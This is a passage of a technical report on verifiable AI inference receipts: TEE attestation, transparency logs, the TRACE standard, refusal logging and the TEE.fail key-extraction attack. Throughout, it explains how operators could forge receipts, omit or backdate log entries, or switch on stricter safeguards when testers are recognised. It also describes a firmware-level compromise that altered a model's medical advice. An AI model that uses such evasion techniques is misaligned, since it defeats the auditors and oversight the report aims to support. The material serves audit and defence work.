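If one of these fails, so do the guarantees that depend on it. A careful verifier can check the key and the certificates, but it has to trust the chip vendor for the hardware. AIR also has no mechanism for withdrawing receipts from a platform that later turns out to be insecure.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the time in a receipt is only as reliable as the workload's clock. A Nitro enclave has no independent source of time and uses its host's clock. A TDX virtual machine has a hardware counter, but the counter's rate can vary. An operator who needs to prove when an inference ran has to get a timestamp from a third party.

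The model hash identifies files, not the computation the machine performed. A workload could load and hash the full-precision weights, then compress them to save memory and answer with the compressed version. The receipt would be accurate, but the customer would still have received the kind of substitute that buyers of model access worry about. Depending on the hashing method, the hash may also leave out the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The receipt doesn't include sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. A later version might add them, but Tsyrulnikov warns that a verifier generally couldn't confirm them by running the model again, because results on production accelerators vary slightly from run to run.

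Many receipts reuse one start-up attestation to reduce overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for several parties who want to analyse private data together, estimates that a hardware attestation for every inference would account for most of the system's overhead. It therefore uses a Merkle tree, in which software combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, and the hardware signs that one. With four results whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the hardware signs H(H(A, B), H(C, D)), where H is the hash function. The party that owns C needs only D and H(A, B) to recompute the signed value, and learns nothing about the other parties' data. The hardware signs after the outputs exist, so the signature ties them to the attested machine more closely in time than a start-up attestation does. However, software still computes the hashes, so it could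 supply false ones.

AIR also leaves out the GPU. Tsyrulnikov tested the format on a Google machine with an H100 GPU, and the receipt contained only the CPU's measurements. A large model would do most of its arithmetic on the GPU, so a verifier would have to check the GPU's attestation separately.

Cyntrisec's own software can issue receipts on Nitro, TDX and Google's Confidential Space, but so far it performs the complete hardware check only on Nitro. The Nitro test machine had no GPU. On the other two platforms, the receipt refers to an attestation made at start-up, while a separate attestation covers the signing key. The draft rules out that arrangement as proof of a TEE, so for now those receipts count only as signed log entries.

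Ansari is more optimistic about the underlying infrastructure. The survey rates attested inference inside a TEE as "near-term" and estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for it within two to three years by adapting existing cloud products. Providers still need to integrate it into the services that customers use.

### Dishonest software and false receipts

The main objection to AIR is that the workload may not be trustworthy. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for mathematical proofs of inference, describes a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A program that deliberately writes false model hashes would still get a genuine attestation because, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a TEE will faithfully execute any code.

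Attestation does make this kind of cheating riskier. The operator has to commit to one program, because switching to another would change the measurements.

To check whether that program ever signs a false receipt, a verifier needs its source code and a way to confirm that the source matches the measurement. Reproducible builds make this possible because anyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes confidential-inference services in which the operator publishes the source and the hashes of the compiled code, and public logs preserve the attestations, so an auditor can still check months later what ran on a given day.

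Publishing source code helps only if reviewers catch its flaws, and their record so far is mixed. A flaw in Venice's encryption went undetected through four volunteer reviews between March and November 2026, including one by Miller. A company called teemoon reviewed all of the dozens of software images that NEAR AI, a provider of confidential inference, had released since July. It flagged a missing password but overlooked the steps that an attacker used in November to run malicious code in NEAR AI's system. The hardware worked as intended and the operator was honest, but if the service had been issuing receipts, an attacker in that position might have been able to obtain valid signatures on false ones. According to Miller, the only professional audit of this software was a 2025 review of one component that several providers share.

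Many operators will not publish their serving code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes checking secret code with two TEEs. The first compiles the source and signs a certificate that links the source's hash to the hash of the finished program. The second runs automated audits on the source and signs the results with the same source hash. A verifier with both certificates knows that the running program came from source that passed the audits, without seeing the source or the program. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security flaws. Such a tool is unlikely to notice a deliberately false model hash, so someone would have to write an audit that can detect one before using this method for receipts.

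Formal verification, a mathematical proof about everything a program can do, would be stronger than either reading or scanning. Kang (2026) explains in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* why it may be necessary. In an earlier audit of six TEE-based inference systems, Kang's group found nine recurring kinds of failure. Systems could pass verification even when the model was wrong, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same inference.

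Kang presents two systems that aim to prove zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep customers' data. The first, Verity, serves Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its proof establishes that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the response returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. This comes close to answering the objection that the workload could credit a small model's answer to a large one. To rule that out, the proof would also have to cover the code that writes receipts.

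The second system, Bastion, applies to an existing inference program, llama2.c. It proves that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. That protects the customer's data, but such a program could still give a wrong answer, so the proof would not show that a receipt is true. Both programs are also far smaller than the software behind a commercial service, which serves many customers at once on several GPUs and changes often. Formal verification is a good reply to the objection in principle, but a large provider couldn't use it yet.

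The hardware could also attest the computation itself. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) builds on proof of execution. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and names a function, and the device's root of trust attests that this function ran to completion on a certain input and produced a certain output. The workload then no longer writes the record of its own behaviour. The method suits small devices with simple software. In a data centre, the "function" would have to include the serving program, the driver and the work on the GPU, and a verifier would still need to know what that code does.

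### Receipts without a TEE

Other designs give up the TEE to make receipts easier to issue. In Chueayen's format, the issuer signs a short text record with an ordinary key and no special hardware. The record includes a hash of the request, the model's name and an outcome such as ALLOWED or BLOCKED, but no hash of the model or the response. The clinic could use it to show that the operator accepted its request, but not what the model returned. Unlike AIR, the format covers requests that the issuer refused to pass to a model, which matters to a regulator who wants to know whether a safety filter worked. Chueayen treats AIR as a solution to a different problem and relies on platform attestation to establish which model ran.

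*AEX* (2026) also works without special hardware, but it does cover the response. The provider adds a signed statement to its ordinary reply, linking the request to the complete output. An intermediary that rewrites the prompt or filters the answer signs a further receipt for the change. The clinic could then show what text it received, trace it back to its source and identify who had altered it. It would have to trust every signer in the chain, and none of them would provide hardware evidence about the software that produced the answer.

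In a third approach, a TPM signs every record. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes that the signed list include the model's compression level and the inference software version, both of which AIR lacks. An auditor checks the TPM's certificates and signature, then compares the machine's measurements, the model hash and the response hash with known values. The paper reports no test of the scheme.

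*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a test of a similar design, in which software combines the hash of an AI agent's outcome with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM signs the result together with the machine's measurements. An old signed statement failed when the verifier sent a new nonce, and a genuine statement failed when someone attached a different outcome. The test used a software imitation of a TPM on a single workstation, so it shows that the checks work but not how well a real chip would protect the key or how many records it could sign per second.

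A TPM that signs each record can tie it to a fresh nonce, which AIR's start-up attestation cannot do. But a TPM does not isolate the workload's memory, so an administrator could alter the running program after the TPM has measured it. The TPM would then keep signing with the old measurements.

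## TRACE and transparency logs: from single receipts to a full record

An AIR receipt covers one inference, and Tsyrulnikov leaves logs to a later version of the format. An operator with a million receipts can therefore delete one, reorder others or add a new one months later, and every remaining receipt will still pass its checks. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an IETF draft, states that each record verifies on its own "but the collection proves nothing". Hash chains and Merkle trees link records so that a verifier can detect such changes.

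### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest receipt and the hash before it:

tip(n) = H(tip(n−1), receipt n)

The chain starts from a string of zeros. Altering receipt 3 changes the hash after it and every later hash, up to the newest one, called the tip. A verifier who saved yesterday's tip can detect any change to the receipts up to that point.

Kao (2026) proves this in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. An attacker's chance of finding two different sequences with the same tip is at most n times the chance of breaking the hash function, where n is the length of the longer sequence. With SHA-256, this chance is negligible even for a billion receipts. Kao, whose company works on AI for regulated industries, calls the property "non-equivocation", but that term overstates the result. The theorem shows that one tip fits only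 one history, but a dishonest operator can still keep two chains with different tips and show one to its customers and the other to a regulator.

Long chains are also slow to check. To prove that receipt 8 is in a chain of a billion, the operator has to hand over everything after it, and the verifier has to compute almost a billion hashes.

### Merkle trees

The Merkle trees described earlier, which combine hashes in pairs, need much shorter proofs. With eight receipts, one looks like this, where h6 is the hash of receipt 6 and h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together:

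```
                    root
            /                  \
        h1234                  h5678
       /     \                /     \
     h12     h34            h56     h78
    /  \    /  \           /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4         h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose a customer has receipt 6 and a trusted copy of the root. To prove that the receipt is in the tree, the operator sends three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The customer then does the following:

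1. Hash receipt 6 to get h6.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, receipt 6 is in the tree, and the customer has confirmed this without seeing any other receipt. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Growing from one receipt to a billion takes about 30 doublings, so a proof in a log that size needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

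Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses this design. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, the software also puts a 0 byte in front of the data when it hashes an entry and a 1 byte when it combines two hashes. Otherwise someone could present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as if it were an entry.

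Trees take very little computing time to build and check. On a laptop-class chip, Beshane built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds.

### Signed tree heads and outside witnesses

The log operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries. A verifier only has to store this signed tree head, also called a checkpoint, between visits.

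When the log has grown, the verifier needs to check that the old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose it saved the tree head when the log had six receipts, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log sends h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match the signed tree heads, the first six receipts are unchanged and in the same order. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof contains at most one more hash than the height of the tree, or about 31 for a billion receipts.

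A log can maintain two trees and still provide valid consistency proofs, as long as it gives each visitor proofs from only one of them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could evade their checks this way and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer logs reduce the need for that trust by using witnesses, outside organisations that follow the log. A witness remembers the last tree head it saw and adds its signature to a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. The specification *tlog cosignature* advises clients to look for signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

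The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses must be dishonest for a log to get two conflicting versions signed. If there are ten witnesses and clients require seven signatures, the two versions need fourteen signatures in total, so at least four witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If clients required only five signatures, the log could show one version to five witnesses and the other version to the rest, and all ten could be honest.

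Witnesses do not read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a log of firmware releases, where a witness could not tell whether a release was legitimate. Witnesses for AI receipts are easier to recruit because they never need to see a prompt. But they also can't tell whether a receipt is false, so their signatures don't show that it is true.

### SCITT, the general standard

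In June 2026 the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, which describes a general architecture for such logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). They wrote it with software releases in mind, but the log accepts signed statements about anything.

An issuer, here the AI operator, signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, the party that runs the log. The service checks the submission against its own rules, such as who may submit, then adds the statement to the tree and returns a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", which is easy to confuse with a receipt for an inference. Tsyrulnikov suggests that an operator could register an AIR receipt and get a SCITT receipt in return.

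To protect privacy, the service can store hashes instead of the statements, but the order and timing of entries may still reveal something about the operator's business.

Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can make false statements, and that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. The order of entries may differ from the order in which the issuer signed them, unless the service's rules guarantee a match. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others.

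### TRACE: records for AI agents

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies SCITT and several other standards to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of the specification. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

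The project's package page, *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | Content in the sample | Standard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name of the payments program | SPIFFE, for identifying running programs |
| Model | Provider, name, version, hash of the weights | Two formats for listing software components |
| Environment | AMD's SEV-SNP, with one measurement | RATS and EAT (IETF) |
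| Policy | Hash of the rules, and the mode "enforce" | None |
| Data class | "confidential" | None |
| Tools | Hash of the tool calls, and their number (3) | MCP and A2A, for connecting agents to tools and to each other |
| Software build | Who compiled the program, and a hash | SLSA, for tracing how software was built |
| Verifier's verdict | "affirming" | EAR (IETF draft) |
| Log entry | Address in a public registry | SCITT (IETF) |

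The whole record is one signed token in the IETF's EAT format, which AIR also uses.

TRACE records how an agent ran, but the sample contains no hash of any prompt or answer, so a clinic in a dispute over one reply would get more help from AIR. TRACE is a better fit for a bank that needs to show which rules applied while an agent had access to customer data.

Some of the sample's contents would be hard to back up with hardware. The model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public. An agent that uses Claude over the internet never handles the weights, so its TEE cannot hash them and would have to copy a hash from somewhere else. The tool transcript could also be incomplete, because TRACE's reference software checks only the tool calls that pass through it. An agent with another route to the network could act without leaving an entry.

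The sample also contains a date error. Its time field decodes to 23 June 2025, but the address of its log entry is dated 23 June 2026. This is harmless in a made-up example, but a verifier of real records would have to compare the two dates.

### Who backs TRACE, and what exists so far

OPAQUE, which contributed TRACE, sells confidential-computing systems (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). The Linux Foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi, as co-developers, but the institute's announcement describes Microsoft only as a supporter (TII, 2026). AMD and Intel make the chips whose attestations TRACE relies on, so most of the backers stand to gain if customers start to demand such records. This is a reason to discount their publicity, but not to distrust the format,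 which anyone can inspect. OPAQUE's chief executive told the press that if TRACE were widely used, people could limit what AI agents may do and "prove what they actually did", but a TRACE record can show at most what the attested software detected and recorded.

The June 2026 release of TRACE included a public Merkle-tree registry and working reference software for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware. It was labelled a "Developer Preview" and carried a warning about breaking changes. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the Python package in ten weeks, but automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably far smaller. The announcement does not name any organisation that uses TRACE in production.

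OPAQUE's related Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves by attestation that it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it ran the procedure on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. However, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demo runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the code's logic works, but outsiders cannot use them to confirm OPAQUE's result on real chips.

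### Storing the record before releasing the answer

Even an honest operator can lose a record if the machine crashes before storing it. RuntimeGuard-AI, the system in Beshane's August 2026 experiment, is meant to make that risk explicit. Beshane rebuilt it after the released prototype of an earlier version failed to reproduce that version's published performance claims.

For each request, the program applies a content rule, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The caller chooses how long to wait by picking one of three modes. In "buffered" mode, the record may still be in temporary memory when the receipt goes out, and the receipt marks the record as not durable. In the other two modes, the program first waits for the operating system to report that the record is in permanent storage. One of these modes also waits for the file's metadata, which made almost no difference to the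 speed.

The typical delay of 16 milliseconds, mentioned earlier, was mostly time spent in a queue. RuntimeGuard-AI stores one record at a time to keep its numbering in order, so extra workers only wait for each other:

| Workers | Median delay with permanent storage | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 ms | about 243 |
| 4 | about 16 ms | about 243 |
| 8 | about 32 ms | about 243 |

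The storage step therefore takes about 4 milliseconds. Databases often avoid this kind of limit by saving many records in one step. Beshane measured only record-by-record storage, but an operator who saved records in groups could probably handle far more requests on the same disk.

After a crash, the program checks the whole log before it accepts new requests. It discards the last record if the crash cut it off. If any complete record is damaged, or if a number is missing from the sequence, it refuses to open the log. Customers who don't know whether a request went through before the crash can safely send it again. If it did, the program returns the original decision and does not create a second record. The program rejects any request that reuses an earlier request's identifier with different content. Opening, checking and sorting a log of 100,000 records took just under one second.

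The experiment ran on a single computer without an AI model, and its content rule was a fixed text pattern. Durability also depends on the disk and operating system, since some hardware could report a record as stored before it is.

RuntimeGuard-AI gives much less protection against its own operator. Someone with full control of the machine could replace the log with last week's copy, which would pass every check after a restart because it was once valid. Only a customer with a newer receipt, or an outsider with a newer tree head, could show that records were missing.

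### Inferences that nobody enters

A transparency log makes it hard to remove an entry, but it doesn't stop the operator from leaving an inference out in the first place. Delayed registration makes such omissions easier. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, suggests that a basic deployment register its records once a day and a high-assurance one within seconds. With daily registration, an operator has up to a day to look through its records and decide which ones to leave out.

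**Mandatory submission.** In Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject any website certificate that is not in a log, so companies that issue certificates have a strong reason to log them all. The rule works because a certificate is useless until somebody shows it to a browser. An inference, however, can be useful without any outsider seeing it, such as when an operator runs a model on its own data or a government runs one for its military. A law or treaty could still require operators to log every inference, but an inspector would need some other way to notice a missing one.

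Customers' software could refuse any answer that arrives without a receipt and an inclusion proof, much as browsers enforce Certificate Transparency. Certificate Transparency originally let a log return a signed timestamp as a promise to add the entry later. In newer logs, according to Valsorda, clients check the inclusion proof itself, so nobody has to check later that the log kept its promise.

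Customers can catch an operator leaving answers out of the log even if only some of them check. Suppose an operator leaves out 1% of its answers at random. If customers look up 300 answers, the chance that all 300 are in the log is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching the operator. This works only if the operator cannot tell which customers will check. It also fails when the customer would rather have no record, or when the customer and the operator are the same organisation. Client checks could therefore work well for a public chatbot but would give a treaty inspector almost no evidence about secret internal use. To detect such use, an inspector needs a count made outside the operator's software, for example from a recording of all traffic at the data centre's boundary.

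Some security chips contain a **monotonic counter**, a number that can only go up and keeps its value when the machine restarts. AIR's sequence number, by contrast, resets when the workload restarts. Suppose the workload has to raise the counter before it releases each answer, and writes the new value into the receipt. If the log holds receipts 1 to 500 and 502 to 900, receipt 501 is missing. If the chip then signs a statement that the counter stands at 950, the last 50 receipts are missing too. The same check would expose an operator who replaced the current log with last week's copy.

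The idea has a long history in distributed systems research. Birkholz and colleagues cite *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007), in which Chun, Maniatis and colleagues proposed a small trusted component that holds a log. The rest of the machine can add entries but not change them. Because the component signs the content of each numbered position, the machine cannot report entry 12 as "yes" to one party and "no" to another.

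The counters in many security chips are slow and wear out with use, so a busy service would have to raise the counter once per batch of receipts. The operator could then drop a receipt before closing the batch. A crash at the wrong moment leaves the same gap as a deletion, which gives a dishonest operator an excuse, although frequent crashes would look suspicious. The larger problem is that the counter goes up only when software raises it. An operator can run a second copy of the model, on the same chip or another one, with software that never touches the counter. A counter can therefore prove that a particular attested workload has handed over all its receipts, but it cannot show that no other workload exists.

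**Records of refusals.** A log may also leave out requests that a model refused, or list refusals that never happened. Kamimura's draft responds to a January 2026 incident in which the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images. By Kamimura's account, Grok's provider claimed at the time that moderation was working. Outsiders could not check whether the system had refused anything.

Under the draft, the system records an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check. It later records exactly one outcome for that attempt: a refusal, a generated output or an error. An auditor can then check that the totals agree:

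attempts = refusals + outputs + errors

The auditor also matches each outcome to its attempt. An attempt with no outcome suggests that the system is still working on the request or that someone has withheld the result. An outcome with no attempt may have been fabricated.

The totals still agree if the operator deletes an attempt together with its outcome. A transparency log can reveal that deletion if the operator had already registered the pair, but nothing in the scheme will reveal an attempt the operator never registered. Kamimura adds that trusted hardware alone would not prove that every request was logged.

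The draft stores only a hash of each prompt, to avoid building an archive of harmful material. But a plain hash may hide little, because anyone can guess a prompt and check whether its hash matches. In the draft's own example, the visible part of the prompt's hash matches the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!". As of October 2026, Kamimura knew of no implementation outside the organisation behind the draft, and no court, regulator or auditor had accepted a file of such records as evidence.

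*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) starts from tests instead of the operator's logs. A tester attacks a live system that supervises AI agents, and a signed file lists every attack, the system's stated reason for refusing it, and the events that would have been recorded if the attack had succeeded. This gives outsiders direct evidence that the safeguards worked against those attacks on that day. It cannot show how the system treated anyone else's requests, and an operator that recognised the tester could turn on stricter safeguards during the test.

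## When attestation keys leak: TEE.fail and the value of old receipts

A transparency log can show that a receipt is old and unaltered, but the receipt's link to real hardware depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who copies that key can use an ordinary computer to sign an attestation for any program and any receipt key. In October 2025, university researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack they used to obtain attestation keys from fully updated servers and make false GPU attestations pass, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

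*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a false attestation that received "UpToDate", the best rating from Intel's standard checks, even though its measurements were nonsensical. (The essay is by an employee of Ritual, a company whose network relies on TEEs.) The rating reflects how recent a machine's patches are and doesn't show whether someone has copied its key. A verifier who compared the measurements with the expected values would have rejected the false attestation, but those values are often public, so a forger can copy them.

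### What the chip makers promise

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In a related notice, Intel (2025) says the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access. NVIDIA's white paper likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

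Ordinary cloud customers can tolerate this gap because they mostly worry about hackers and rogue administrators, and the cloud company's guards and cameras keep strangers away from the servers.

In an audit, however, the party under suspicion employs the guards. An operator that owns the machine can open it at any time, take as long as it likes and try again after a failure. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to cover. Chip makers can reasonably reply that they never promised to protect against it. Either way, an auditor can't use attestation alone to rule out cheating by an owner with the skill to extract a key.

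A treaty inspector also has to worry that a government with power over the chip maker might obtain a key without touching the machine. The Ritual employee speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, which could make this possible.

### A leak in month six

Suppose an operator starts serving a model on 1 January 2027. On 10 June, someone copies the server's attestation key. The chip maker finds out and revokes the key's certificate on 20 September. In November, an auditor examines the year's receipts.

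In July the thief can forge a receipt dated 15 March without the receipt key that the genuine workload used in March. The thief generates a new receipt key, signs a false attestation that ties this key to the approved software, and uses it to sign a receipt with any model hash, prompt and answer.

Without a log, the auditor can't distinguish this forgery from a genuine receipt with the same date. Trusting the dates would mean accepting the forgery, but rejecting everything signed with the revoked key would discard five months of genuine receipts. A nonce from March would reassure only the customer who sent it.

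**With an independently timestamped log**, the auditor can tell the genuine receipt from the forgery. The genuine one is in a tree head that outsiders timestamped in March, and the forgery can't appear in any tree head from before July. An AIR receipt contains the hash of its attestation, so logging the receipt fixes the date of both. Receipts logged up to 9 June stay credible. Those logged between 10 June and 20 September are doubtful even if genuine, because the thief could have forged them.

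The auditor still has to know when the key leaked, and usually only the thief knows that. An auditor who used the revocation date as the cut-off would accept 102 days of doubtful receipts. The standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for the date of the suspected leak, but someone has to work out that date first.

### Forward-secure signing

Forward-secure signing limits the damage in another way: the signer regularly replaces its key and destroys the old one, so a thief can't steal it later. In a simple version with monthly keys, the chip would do the following:

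1. Before the year starts, it generates a main key pair and twelve monthly key pairs.
2. It uses the main secret key to sign a certificate for each monthly public key, naming the month in which that key is valid.
3. It destroys the main secret key, so nobody can certify a second key for March. The chip maker certifies the main public key, and verifiers keep a copy.
4. During January, it signs attestations with the January key.
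5. At the end of January, it destroys that secret key and switches to February's. It does the same every month.

The workload obtains a new attestation each month. An auditor with a March receipt checks that the attestation's signature matches the March key, that the main key certified the March key, and that the receipt's date falls in March.

A thief who breaks in on 10 June finds the keys for June to December. The March key no longer exists, so the thief can't produce a March attestation. But all June attestations become doubtful, including those from the nine days before the leak. Shorter key periods would leave fewer of these earlier attestations in doubt.

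The chip doesn't have to store all the remaining keys. It can derive each month's secret from the previous one with a hash function:

secret(n+1) = H(secret(n))

At the start, it computes the whole chain once to derive and certify the public keys, then keeps only the first secret. Each month it hashes the current secret to get the next one and erases the old one. A thief who steals June's secret can compute July's, but can't reverse the hash to recover May's.

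| Receipt | No log | Independently timestamped log | Monthly forward-secure keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 15 March | Looks the same as a forgery | Credible | Credible |
| Forged in July, dated 15 March | Can pass | Fails: no log entry before July | Fails: the forger has no March key |
| Honest, 3 June | Looks the same as a forgery | Credible | Doubtful |
| Any receipt from 5 August | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
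| Any receipt from 5 October | Auditor rejects it | Auditor rejects it | Auditor rejects it |

New firmware gives an NVIDIA GPU a new attestation key but doesn't change the fused secret it is derived from, so the GPU could presumably derive the old key again if someone reloaded the old firmware.

A workload could sign its receipts with monthly keys without new hardware. But the July forger could generate another set of monthly keys and sign a false attestation for them, so the operator would also have to record the genuine main public key and its attestation in an outside log in January. That one entry would protect the whole year's receipts against backdating, but not against deletion.

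Both methods depend on the key having been secret until June. An operator that copied its own key on 1 January could forge receipts from the first day and log each one on time. It would still have to choose its false answers before it knew which ones somebody would dispute, so it could not easily invent a convenient reply for the clinic after a patient fell ill. But the log would not reveal that an operator had run a small model all year and named a large one in every receipt.

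### Revocation and firmware renewal

Revocation stops new forgeries once verifiers have the updated list, but someone has to discover the leak first. A thief who uses the key sparingly may never give the chip maker a reason to revoke it. According to the release notes for its attestation software, Intel enlarged its verification program to handle long revocation lists. That makes mass revocation more practical, but finding leaked keys is still harder than revoking them.

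Firmware renewal works when software caused the leak. The maker fixes the flaw, updated machines receive new credentials, and verifiers stop accepting the old patch level. Intel calls this process TCB Recovery, and its setup guide lists the patch level as something a verifier can check. AMD has a similar arrangement. After Google researchers reported a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, AMD released an update, and a protected virtual machine can confirm through attestation that the update is installed.

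AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that the company doesn't promise to protect against. AMD still released new firmware for it in December 2025, with a marker that shows whether a machine has the fix. The essay by Ritual's employee argues that no firmware update can fix TEE.fail, and that the weakness will last as long as the affected hardware. New credentials would make the thief's copy of the key useless, but anyone who still had access to the machine could copy the new key as well. In the example, receipts from after September should therefore be trusted only if the thief has lost that access.

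### Proof of who guards the machine

If physical access is the weak point, a verifier needs evidence about the building as well as the chip. An attestation normally contains no evidence about the building, so a server in a guarded data centre and one in somebody's basement would produce the same report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveys how blockchain networks that rely on TEEs responded to the 2025 attacks. Every network that published a response either already had some control over who could join, beyond requiring a valid attestation, or added one.

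Each Intel attestation comes with a certificate that identifies the physical processor, and anyone can now check Google's public registry to see whether that processor belongs to Google. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the lookup to its verification software. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* also shows customers how to tie an attestation to a particular virtual machine. The lookup service probably dates from 2026, since the essay, written after the TEE.fail announcement, describes it as unfinished. Google may later retire or sell the server, so an auditor who relies on old receipts should have saved a dated copy of the lookup result.

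Intel is preparing a version that any owner could use. The July 2026 draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first release of a supporting tool, which so far only extracts the machine's identity. According to the essay, nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD.

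Bronk and colleagues provide no way to withdraw an individual endorsement after a key leaks, and endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default. They recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner, which gives it a new identity. But a thief who kept the old key and endorsement could keep presenting both until the endorsement expired, unless Intel also revoked the certificate.

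Other designs add evidence from sources besides the chip maker. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the chip's attestation with evidence rooted in the data centre, and reports tests on Google servers with Intel processors. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the two roots of trust as the chip maker and the data-centre operator. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that particular machines are under a provider's control. According to the essay, that human check is the only level in operation, and the alliance's promised public registry can't yet be searched. *V-PEA* (Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from May, combines evidence about a machine's software with evidence about its location, on the grounds that neither is enough alone.

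All these methods help most when the organisation that controls the machine is not the one being audited. If a small company rents servers from Google, proof that the machine belongs to Google makes it much less likely that the company opened it. But if Google itself is under audit, its statement that it owns the machine adds almost no assurance.

An auditor of a large operator or a state would need custody evidence, such as seals, cameras or inspections, from someone other than the party being audited. It could also supply the missing date in the example. If an inspector sealed the server on 1 January and found the seal intact on 1 June, the key probably had not leaked through physical access before then. Receipts that entered an outside log by 1 June would remain credible even if nobody learned when the theft happened. A seal that a skilled operator could replace would not support that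 conclusion, which is one reason for the interest in tamper-proof enclosures.

### Two vendors and stronger memory

The usual pairing of a CPU and a GPU doesn't give an auditor two independent checks, even though the attestations come from two chip makers. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack on the CPU "also breaks GPU attestation".

Suppose each of two chips has an independent 10% chance of a leaked key. If a leak from either chip is enough to defeat the combined attestation, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, compared with 10% for one chip. If the auditor instead has the same request run on two separate machines and compares the answers, a forger needs both keys, and the chance falls to 1%.

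The second arrangement needs different owners as well as different chip makers, because a single owner could open both machines. It also roughly doubles the computation and exposes the prompt to a second operator. Because TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, the true chance of losing both keys is probably well above 1%.

Stronger memory protection would address the cause. Intel recommends an existing integrity mode against one of the earlier physical attacks, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but its notice on TEE.fail offers no such remedy. According to a press report quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, early TEEs used stronger encryption for at most 256 megabytes, and extending it to the terabytes in a modern server would seriously reduce performance. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that NVIDIA announced a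 security platform in October 2026 that the company says is meant to prevent hardware attacks. Even if the platform works, it can't restore confidence in receipts from older machines.

### A change beneath the operating system

A receipt can also be wrong when no key has leaked. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) announced an October 2026 demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium, which showed that a compromise beneath the operating system can alter a model's answers. In one case, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

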